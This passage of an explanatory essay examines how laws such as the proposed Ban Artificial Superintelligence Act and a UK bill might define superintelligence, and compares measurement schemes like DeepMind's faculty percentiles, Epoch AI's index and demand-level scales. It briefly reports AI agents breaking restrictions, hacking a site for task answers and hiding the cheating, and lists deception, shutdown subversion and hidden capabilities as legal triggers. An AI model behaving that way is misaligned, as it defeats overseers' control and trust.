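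People can also disagree while using the same words. Huang and Agüera y Arcas both say that AGI is here, but if Agüera y Arcas is right, Astra's release had nothing to do with AGI's arrival. Johnson and Marcus both reject Huang's claim. Johnson argues that no definition is stable enough to judge it by, while Marcus has published a test that Astra could in principle pass.

New models can quickly change the answers to the factual questions. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the combined index, ranked the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra highest. A task that Astra failed in September might be easy for either of them. But a better model won't settle whether AGI means breadth, efficient learning or paid work, so people can have the same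 argument after each release.

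## Laws that depend on a level of intelligence

To base a legal duty on how intelligent a system is, lawmakers need a measure of intelligence that a judge can apply and whose result a developer can predict. People can go on disagreeing about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, but a court has to settle the question when someone may go to prison over the answer.

American law already makes some decisions about people depend partly on their intelligence. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court barred states from executing people with an intellectual disability, and courts use IQ scores as part of the evidence. Florida refused to hear any further evidence of disability from prisoners who scored above 70. The Court rejected this cutoff in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) because it ignored measurement error. A prisoner who scores 71 one day could easily score 69 on another. Still, the courts had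 tests with a large comparison sample and known reliability, and could also consider how the prisoner coped with daily life, whereas no comparable test exists for AI systems.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime to build an AI system above a certain level of intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. It is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

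### What the bill would ban

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published a summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* three weeks before the bill itself. The summary defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that fits either definition would be illegal.

One definition covers AI systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording seems to have narrowed by the time the sponsors introduced the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only equalled people would no longer count, and neither would one that beat them in 30 domains out of 100.

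The other definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". It doesn't mention human performance, so a system with a few very dangerous skills could meet it while being worse than people at most things. Nobody can safely test this ability directly, so an inspector would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether the system can break into a computer network or copy itself to another machine. In the summary, disempowerment also includes "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. Undermining a government takes much less than overthrowing it, and a prosecutor might apply the word to a program that spreads convincing rumours about an election.

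People who break the law could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these, and any one would be enough. Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five:

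- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be resisting shutdown. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of the dangerous abilities the bill would ban.

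### Which humans, which domains, which test

The comparison with human performance doesn't specify which humans. Suppose a tester compares three AI systems with a representative sample of adults in ten domains, and "most" means more than half of the domains. The verdicts depend on whether a system has to beat the median adult or nearly all adults, taken here as 99 per cent of them:

| System | Percentile among adults | Must beat the median adult | Must beat 99 per cent of adults |
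|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60th in all ten domains | Banned | Allowed |
| B | 99.5th in six, 20th in four | Banned | Banned |
| C | 99.5th in five, 45th in five | Allowed | Allowed |

Under the median reading, the ban covers System A, which is slightly better than an ordinary person at everything, though few people would call it superintelligence. The ban does not cover System C, which is far more impressive in half of the domains.

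As with Nilsson's list of jobs, whether C is legal also depends on how the tester divides the domains. If mathematics is one of C's strong domains and the tester splits it into algebra and geometry, C excels in six domains out of eleven and becomes illegal under both readings, although the system has not changed.

If the domains were academic and office subjects such as mathematics, programming, law and translation, the median reading would almost certainly ban the best models of 2026, because most adults can't write a working program or prove a theorem. Under the 99 per cent reading, the result would depend more on whether the list included tasks such as remembering a client for months.

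A law could also use a stricter standard. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko said the best definition of superintelligence was the top level of Google DeepMind's scale for AGI (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). To reach that level, a system must outperform every person, so A, B and C would all be legal under this definition.

The choice of test could matter as much as the choice of people. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The summary's phrase about easy modification suggests that the higher score should count, since a harness is easy to add. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, because users could add one too, but it would make developers responsible for the effects of harnesses that other people had not yet built.

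Under the sponsors' proposal, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban with advice from a board of experts, and it could presumably choose a test. This only partly settles who decides, because in a criminal trial a jury would have to decide whether the system fitted the definition. Schlangen adds that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and developers can't easily judge the risk of breaking the ban when they don't know which systems it covers.

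The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI is much clearer and would be the easiest part to enforce, because it depends on the amount of computation used in training and doesn't refer to intelligence. Stan reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The pause would take effect at once and last until the new department had enough staff and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

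### The objection that the bill covers today's AI

One objection is that the bill does not distinguish superintelligence from human-level AI. Roll Call notes that "superintelligence" generally means AI that surpasses AGI, which would only equal human reasoning. A Senate bill from July 2025 would have a defence committee study AGI, which it defines, according to BillTrack50, as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The sponsors' summary of the superintelligence bill uses almost the same wording for superintelligence. If Congress passed both bills with those definitions, the committee would be studying how to prepare for a technology that the other law had banned.

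This objection is strong against the summary but weaker against the introduced bill, which apparently requires a system to exceed human performance. It still partly applies to the bill, because a system can exceed the median adult in most domains and still be roughly human-level, as System A is.

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill's list of precursors would outlaw models that leading laboratories already have. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list.

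There is good evidence that the models have at least one of these traits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research and development. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. A defence lawyer could argue that doing 26 per cent of the work does not amount to automating "the process" of research, but would find it harder to deny that the models had "greatly" accelerated it.

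The trait of deceiving humans could cover even more. A chatbot that can play poker well can bluff, and bluffing is deception. Schlangen describes the bill as barring anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait, even internally. That would seem to apply to a university that keeps a deceptive model to study deception. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs.

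Gary Marcus, who doubts that AGI has arrived, also opposes the bill. He responded to its announcement in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), before the full text was public. He supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he considers a permanent ban by one country too broad and expects it to leave the United States behind. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard benchmarking is, and says it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules".

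Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers freely build narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after convincing a capable independent authority that they had enough control over those systems. This proposal still depends on a level of intelligence, but crossing it would oblige developers to provide evidence, so an error in measuring the level would be less serious. The level would also move, because a system at the frontier in 2026 might be well below it by 2028.

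### The case for acting before the level is reached

Supporters of the bill argue that a ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it, because a law that first applied afterwards would be useless if the system could escape human control. Sanders compares AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff and says they should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

The sponsors argue that control is already failing. In July 2026, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Axios reports that the agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to a task they had been set, and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders's office. None of this required superintelligence, which supports a trigger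 below that level. Cappelletti quotes supporting statements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

On this view, the list of precursors is not flawed for covering some existing models. The sponsors cited the capabilities of today's models as a reason to act, so they may well have meant to include them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes halting dangerous advances in capability before superintelligence exists.

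The argument for an early trigger is convincing in principle, and other laws work this way. Countries limit drivers' blood alcohol even though most drivers slightly over the limit get home safely. But that limit is a number police can check at the roadside. The sponsors still have to show that "deceive humans" is a good place to draw the line, and say how much deception is too much. The argument for acting early supports the pause better, because developers can tell in advance whether the pause applies to them.

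### The British bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence without comparing it to human intelligence. The definition, quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers a system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

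Under this wording, it doesn't matter whether AI is compared with the median adult or the best expert. A model that is brilliant at mathematics but has no access to other computers would probably be legal, while one that is mediocre at conversation but could take over the electricity grid would not. The definition also fits the concerns of both bills' sponsors. Casar described superintelligence on air as AI that goes beyond humans' ability "to control it or turn it off" (Grabien, *Dem Rep. Casar*).

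The word "circumvent" sets a low bar if it includes evading a regulator's inspection once, although the damage to national security must also be serious. An ordinary hacking program might qualify if it could disable the emergency services. Because the definition concerns what a system can do, a court may have to judge a system that has never done any harm. An earlier amendment that Sobel supported had a stricter definition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system had to be able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upset international stability. It had to meet all three conditions, whereas one precursor is enough for the American ban.

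Sobel's bill also restricts precursors and creates criminal offences, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government was instead considering narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October it proposed a clause giving itself very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Broad discretion removes the need to define superintelligence, but companies then have to guess what officials will object to.

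### Naming particular capabilities

Lawmakers could instead name the abilities that worry them and attach duties to each. In November 2026 Casar suggested a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Schlangen found that the act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

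A drafter could define the level of intelligence by the share of AI research that systems do with only high-level supervision. If a law had set the limit at 25 per cent, Anthropic would have gone from 1 per cent to over the limit in five months. This rule would be clearer than a comparison with human intelligence, but the figure comes from the company's own records. A company near the limit could lower its figure by having an employee look over more of the work, just as a bank could have a clerk approve decisions without reading them.

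The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would monitor the same ability without banning it. The bill would track how capable frontier systems are at doing AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Monitoring can use a rougher definition than a ban, because including a harmless system leads to some paperwork rather than a prison sentence.

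According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the "adverse AI incidents" listed in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", such as deceiving operators or hiding true capabilities. An incident is easier to prove than a capacity, because investigators can examine logs of what a system did. But waiting for an incident gives up some of the early warning that supporters of a ban want. The bill tries to provide that warning separately, through a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

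Specific capabilities are easier to test than general intelligence. To check for hacking ability, a regulator could build 50 computer networks with known defences and count how many an AI system breaks into without help. The regulator would still have to choose a threshold, and testing a list of abilities can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Many abilities also have good uses. For example, the skill used to break into a network can help its owner find weak points before an attacker does.

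Even a specific test can give an unclear result. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly dismantled the team responsible for making such assessments. A law has to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. An unclear result favours the developer under a criminal ban, because the prosecution has to prove that the model has the ability, but it favours caution under a licensing rule such as Aguirre's, because the developer has to show that the model is safe.

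### Testing against criteria that are not public

The US government has begun to examine models before release without publishing its criteria. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. According to the legal publication Lawfare, it calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose the framework's terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government is looking for general intelligence, particular abilities such as hacking, or something else.

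Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, as it does for other benchmarks, but it doesn't justify keeping the criterion secret. Learner drivers know they have to stop at red lights, even though they don't know which route the examiner will choose.

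## Proposals for a common measuring platform

Lawmakers would find it easier to specify a level of intelligence if people and machines already took the same tests. At present they mostly take different tests under different conditions, and developers choose which results to publish. A common measuring platform would need five things:

- Everyone has to attempt the same tasks, or at least tests that overlap. The tasks also have to stay secret, or developers will train on them.
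- Scores need a shared scale, because 70 per cent on a hard test is a better result than 70 per cent on an easy one.
- Testing conditions have to match. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 depending on its harness.
- The human baseline needs a description of who took the test and how the testers chose them.
- An organisation that people trust has to guard the tasks, run the tests and publish the results, including ones that a developer dislikes.

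Nobody has yet built a platform with all five. The anytime intelligence test offered a scale and an endless supply of tasks, but a simple program matched adults on it. More recent proposals mostly start from tasks people already care about.

### Google DeepMind's ten percentiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 comes closest, in theory, to a common measure. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

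An AI system would first attempt many secret tasks for each faculty, and an independent third party would audit both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI, and others should be near the limit of what people can do. The task format should also vary, because a system may do well or badly on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the faculty being tested.

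People would then do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (American high school). Because this sample excludes adults with less schooling, a system would probably rank at a slightly lower percentile than it would among all adults.

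The result is a profile of ten percentiles. If a system beats 620 of 1,000 people on reasoning and 180 on learning, it is at the 62nd percentile for reasoning and the 18th for learning. Averaging these two scores to 40 would hide that it learns badly.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, which is about average for human ability tests, one in eleven would be. By the same calculation, about ten people in eleven would beat a system at the median on every faculty in at least one of them.

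Scoring at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would be a much stronger result. At most 1 per cent of the sample could beat the system on each faculty, so at most 10 per cent could beat it on at least one. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. A sample of 1,000 has only about ten people above the 99th percentile.

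Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the underlying model alone. This is because companies often don't disclose how the parts work, the parts may be hard to separate, and customers use them together. They acknowledge that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the tools and software around it, just as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator.

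Tools can also turn a test of memory into a test of searching the internet, even if people and the AI have the same tools. Testers would have to decide which tools to allow for each task.

The profiles in the paper describe three hypothetical systems, not real models. Burnell and colleagues considered existing benchmarks inadequate because many are public and few cover attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition. They therefore announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the results were due on 1 June. A contest can produce good tasks, but turning scores into percentiles also requires a large sample of people to complete the tasks.

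### How item response theory links different tests

Percentiles work only if the system and the people did the same tasks. Exam boards have a method for comparing students who sat different papers, called item response theory. It places the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question, or item, on one scale. In the simplest model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

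P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A system of ability 1 has these chances:

- on an item of difficulty 0: 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73
- on an item of difficulty 1: 1 / (1 + e^0) = 0.50
- on an item of difficulty 2: 1 / (1 + e^1) = 0.27

Suppose system P takes one test and system Q takes another, and each gets 50 per cent. Nobody can tell which system is better, because one test may be harder. Now suppose both tests also include the same 100 items, whose difficulty the testers set at 0. P solves 73 per cent of these shared items and Q solves 88 per cent, which gives P an ability of 1 and Q an ability of 2.

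The shared items can also be used to estimate how hard the two tests are. P solved half of its own test, so that test has a difficulty of about 1, and by the same reasoning Q's test has a difficulty of about 2. The model predicts that Q would get 73 per cent on P's test and that P would get 27 per cent on Q's, although neither has taken the other's test.

A leak of the shared items would do more damage than a leak of ordinary ones. If Q's real ability is 1 but it has memorised some of the shared items, it may solve 88 per cent of them. The testers would then overrate both Q and the difficulty of Q's test, so they would also overrate any other system that took that test, even one that had never seen a leaked question.

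The method also assumes that if one item is harder than another for one test-taker, it is harder for all of them. This is often roughly true of students who followed the same syllabus, but much less likely to be true when the test-takers include both people and machines.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group, uses this method to compare AI models that have been tested on different benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) treat each benchmark as one item and link benchmarks through the models tested on more than one. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible scores.

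The formula for a model's expected score has one extra number, the slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope shows how sharply a benchmark separates models near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better for separating two models close to 145, while WeirdML is more useful across a wide range of capability.

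Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. As with Celsius, zero on this scale doesn't mean that there is none of the thing being measured, so GPT-5's 15 per cent higher score doesn't mean that it is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The index is most useful for following progress over several years. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a typical benchmark becomes too easy within one to three years. GPT-2, a model from 2019, would score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, while strong recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older language test. Neither benchmark could measure the full difference in ability between these models, but a chain of overlapping benchmarks can. The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch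 AI's *Overview*.

The top of the scale is the least certain part. Nearly every model does badly on a new benchmark, and scores near zero show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores outside that range are little help in placing the model on the scale.

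Ho and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their single number accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variance. It also accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of a separate measure, based on how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can complete. This is useful evidence of validity, but the number and the time-based measure both rise with a model's release date, which strengthens the correlation between them.

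Some models did better or worse on particular tasks than the index predicted. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A programmer who chose a model by the index alone might therefore pick the wrong one.

Like Nilsson's employment test, the index has the weakness that its result depends on how someone divides up the list. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions would be the same. Ho and colleagues could avoid this by using results for individual questions, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

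Inconsistent testing conditions are another problem. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself in a consistent way, but takes other scores from outside sources, which may have used different harnesses and instructions. Epoch AI's summary of the research, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, lists a system for like-for-like comparison among the work still to do.

### Adding people to the index

Epoch AI's index ranks only AI models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups of people, ranging from average humans to committees of experts, and shows why this is difficult. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

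GPQA is harder than ARC-AGI for people but easier for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups' scores. This is a failure of measurement invariance. The researchers' one-number version worked only after they removed eight benchmarks that people find easy, which also removed many of the tasks on which people did best.

The fuller version gives each test-taker four abilities, which the researchers named after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and "legacy QA" (mostly old question-and-answer tests). In this model, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. According to process overlap theory, this often isn't true of people. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

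At the end of August 2026, the analysis put the best models:

- above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning
- about level with a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities
- probably above the average person but below experts on fluid intelligence

These rankings are uncertain because only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and the average test-taker had only about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities, so the researchers assumed that experts were at least as good as generalists at every skill. This is reasonable for questions in the expert's own field, but a chemist isn't necessarily better than other people at abstract puzzles. Even with this assumption, four of the ten runs put the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence.

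The science result is also narrower than it sounds. Skilled generalists scored 22 per cent on the hardest GPQA questions, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers point out that these tests reward recalling facts from a whole field more than doing research. The fluid-intelligence result predates GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores would probably have raised the best models' position.

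### Rating questions by what they demand

Researchers can use Epoch AI's index to rank models, but not to explain why a model fails a particular question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question by the abilities it requires. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-designed the anytime intelligence test, co-led the work.

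Eleven of the 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of different fields, and two record how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. The time scale is included because ten easy sums that earn a mark only if all are right are harder than a single sum, but don't require better arithmetic. A separate percentage shows how hard it is to guess the answer, so a question with four options gets 75%.

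Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten could answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary, middle and secondary school, a first degree and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues based the rule on education statistics rather than people's answers to these questions, so it matches human performance only loosely. For example, far more than one adult in 100 has finished secondary school, though many will have forgotten much of what they learned there.

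Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings, because rating them by hand would be very slow. To check these ratings, five of the researchers also rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale and discussed any large differences. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The check would be stronger if the five raters had not also written the paper.

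The researchers estimate a model's ability on one scale from how often it succeeds at each level, using only questions whose other demands are no higher. Its ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. It correctly answered 62 per cent of the questions used for that estimate. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

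Unlike g, this method can assess a single machine. In item response theory, a question's difficulty depends on how a group of test-takers did on it, so adding new models can change all the scores. Here the difficulty comes from the written descriptions of each level, so adding a new model does not change the older models' scores.

The ratings can also explain failures. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in applied science, which includes medicine. It will probably fail a medical question that needs reasoning at level 1 and knowledge at level 4, because it lacks the medical knowledge. A developer could then give it a medical reference book instead of trying to improve its reasoning.

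Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict success. For each of 15 language models, they trained a small program on the ratings and the model's past results to predict which new questions the model would get right. They compared these programs with a language model they had trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. The score below is the chance that a method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

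| Questions to predict | Using the ratings | Using the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings had a clear advantage on new benchmarks, which are the best guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work. Training the small program also took 4 seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the language model, although this comparison leaves out the time GPT-4o needed to rate the questions.

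The predictions were less accurate for models that reason at length. On new benchmarks, the prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. One likely cause is a shortage of very hard questions, because a method can't identify where a model starts to fail if the model rarely fails. This problem will be worse with the models of late 2026.

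The researchers propose adding levels from 5 to 10. By their rule of thumb, only one person in a billion could answer a question at level 10, or about eight people alive today. No human sample could confirm such a rating, so the top of the scale would depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the descriptions.

The ratings also show that some benchmarks measure more than their names suggest. One civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on several other abilities. Zhou and colleagues published a version of the study in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the study explains why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI can reason: their tests required very different levels of reasoning.

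### How the three proposals compare

| | DeepMind's framework | Epoch AI's index | Demand-level scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can place on the scale | People and whole AI systems, including agents | AI models, and people only with extra assumptions | Language models and questions, and people only by a rule of thumb |
| Main assumption | The ten human faculties also matter for machines | One number captures most of a model's ability | The same demands make a question hard for every model |
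| If the tests become too easy | All systems that beat the whole sample look the same | Harder benchmarks can extend the scale, if enough models take both old and new ones | The scales need levels above 5 |
| If questions leak | Percentiles rise, though secret tasks make leaks less likely | A model's score rises, but less if only one benchmark has leaked | Abilities rise, though the rating for unusual questions gives some warning |

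Of the three proposals, only DeepMind's framework includes a plan to test a described sample of people on the same tasks as the machines. It would therefore be the best choice for testing whether AI has reached human level in a particular faculty. Epoch AI's index would be more useful for comparing two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample, a comparison for which DeepMind's framework would be the worst of the three. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular job would learn more from the demand-level scales, provided the job consists of text-based tasks with clear answers.

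Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, are harder to place on a common scale. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that the word "agent" has no standard definition. A program that calls a calculator and one that pursues a goal for days could both be agents, but they need different tests. They describe one attempt to test agents under equal conditions, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard of 2025. It runs agents on nine benchmarks with a shared harness, takes cost into account and analyses the agents' logs for shortcuts. A shared harness makes the comparison more equal but can still put some models at a disadvantage.

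Wang rejects a common measure for all systems. He argues that comparing the intelligence of systems is meaningless when their builders had very different ideas of intelligence, because the systems have different goals. One can still compare their skill at a particular job. For systems built with similar aims, Wang would accept a rank, such as "more intelligent than 80 per cent of the systems compared so far", but the rank would soon go out of date as new systems appeared.

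This is a good reason not to call any of these scales a measure of intelligence in general. It is a weaker objection to a profile, because a buyer can compare how much two systems remember without considering what their builders wanted. But profiles don't always produce a ranking, because someone still has to choose how to weight the scores.

### AI metrics and the testing body

The discipline of "AI metrics" that Gignac and Szodorai call for would need standard testing procedures and checks of reliability and validity.

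Parts of this discipline already exist. Epoch AI publishes a range of plausible values with each model's score, and Zhou and colleagues checked their scales against questions from new benchmarks. Standard procedures and a proper human baseline are much less developed, partly because they cost more. A researcher can analyse published scores on a laptop, but has to recruit and supervise a thousand adults for a human baseline.

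The testing body also needs to be independent. Google DeepMind wrote the framework of ten faculties and sells models that the framework would measure. It also funded the research behind Epoch AI's index, which some of its staff co-authored, although Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, researchers at Cambridge, Princeton and Microsoft started the collaboration that runs the demand-level platform. These ties don't make the methods wrong, and anyone can check the published ones, but they support the demand by Burnell and colleagues for outside auditors.

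Public institutes could do some of this work. By 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, were testing advanced models, mainly for security risks such as help with cyberattacks. They have experience working with developers and keeping tests secret. But testing whether a model can help an attacker is a narrower task than comparing its performance with that of adults across ten faculties. Europe's standards bodies have the different task of writing technical standards that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act.

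An institute could start with a few hundred secret tasks rather than a full platform. It would give them to each new model under fixed conditions, and to a representative sample of adults every few years. Other testers could send in benchmarks, which the institute would run on the same models to link them to its scale. The institute would have to replace some of the secret tasks regularly, keeping enough of the old ones each time to compare new scores with earlier ones.
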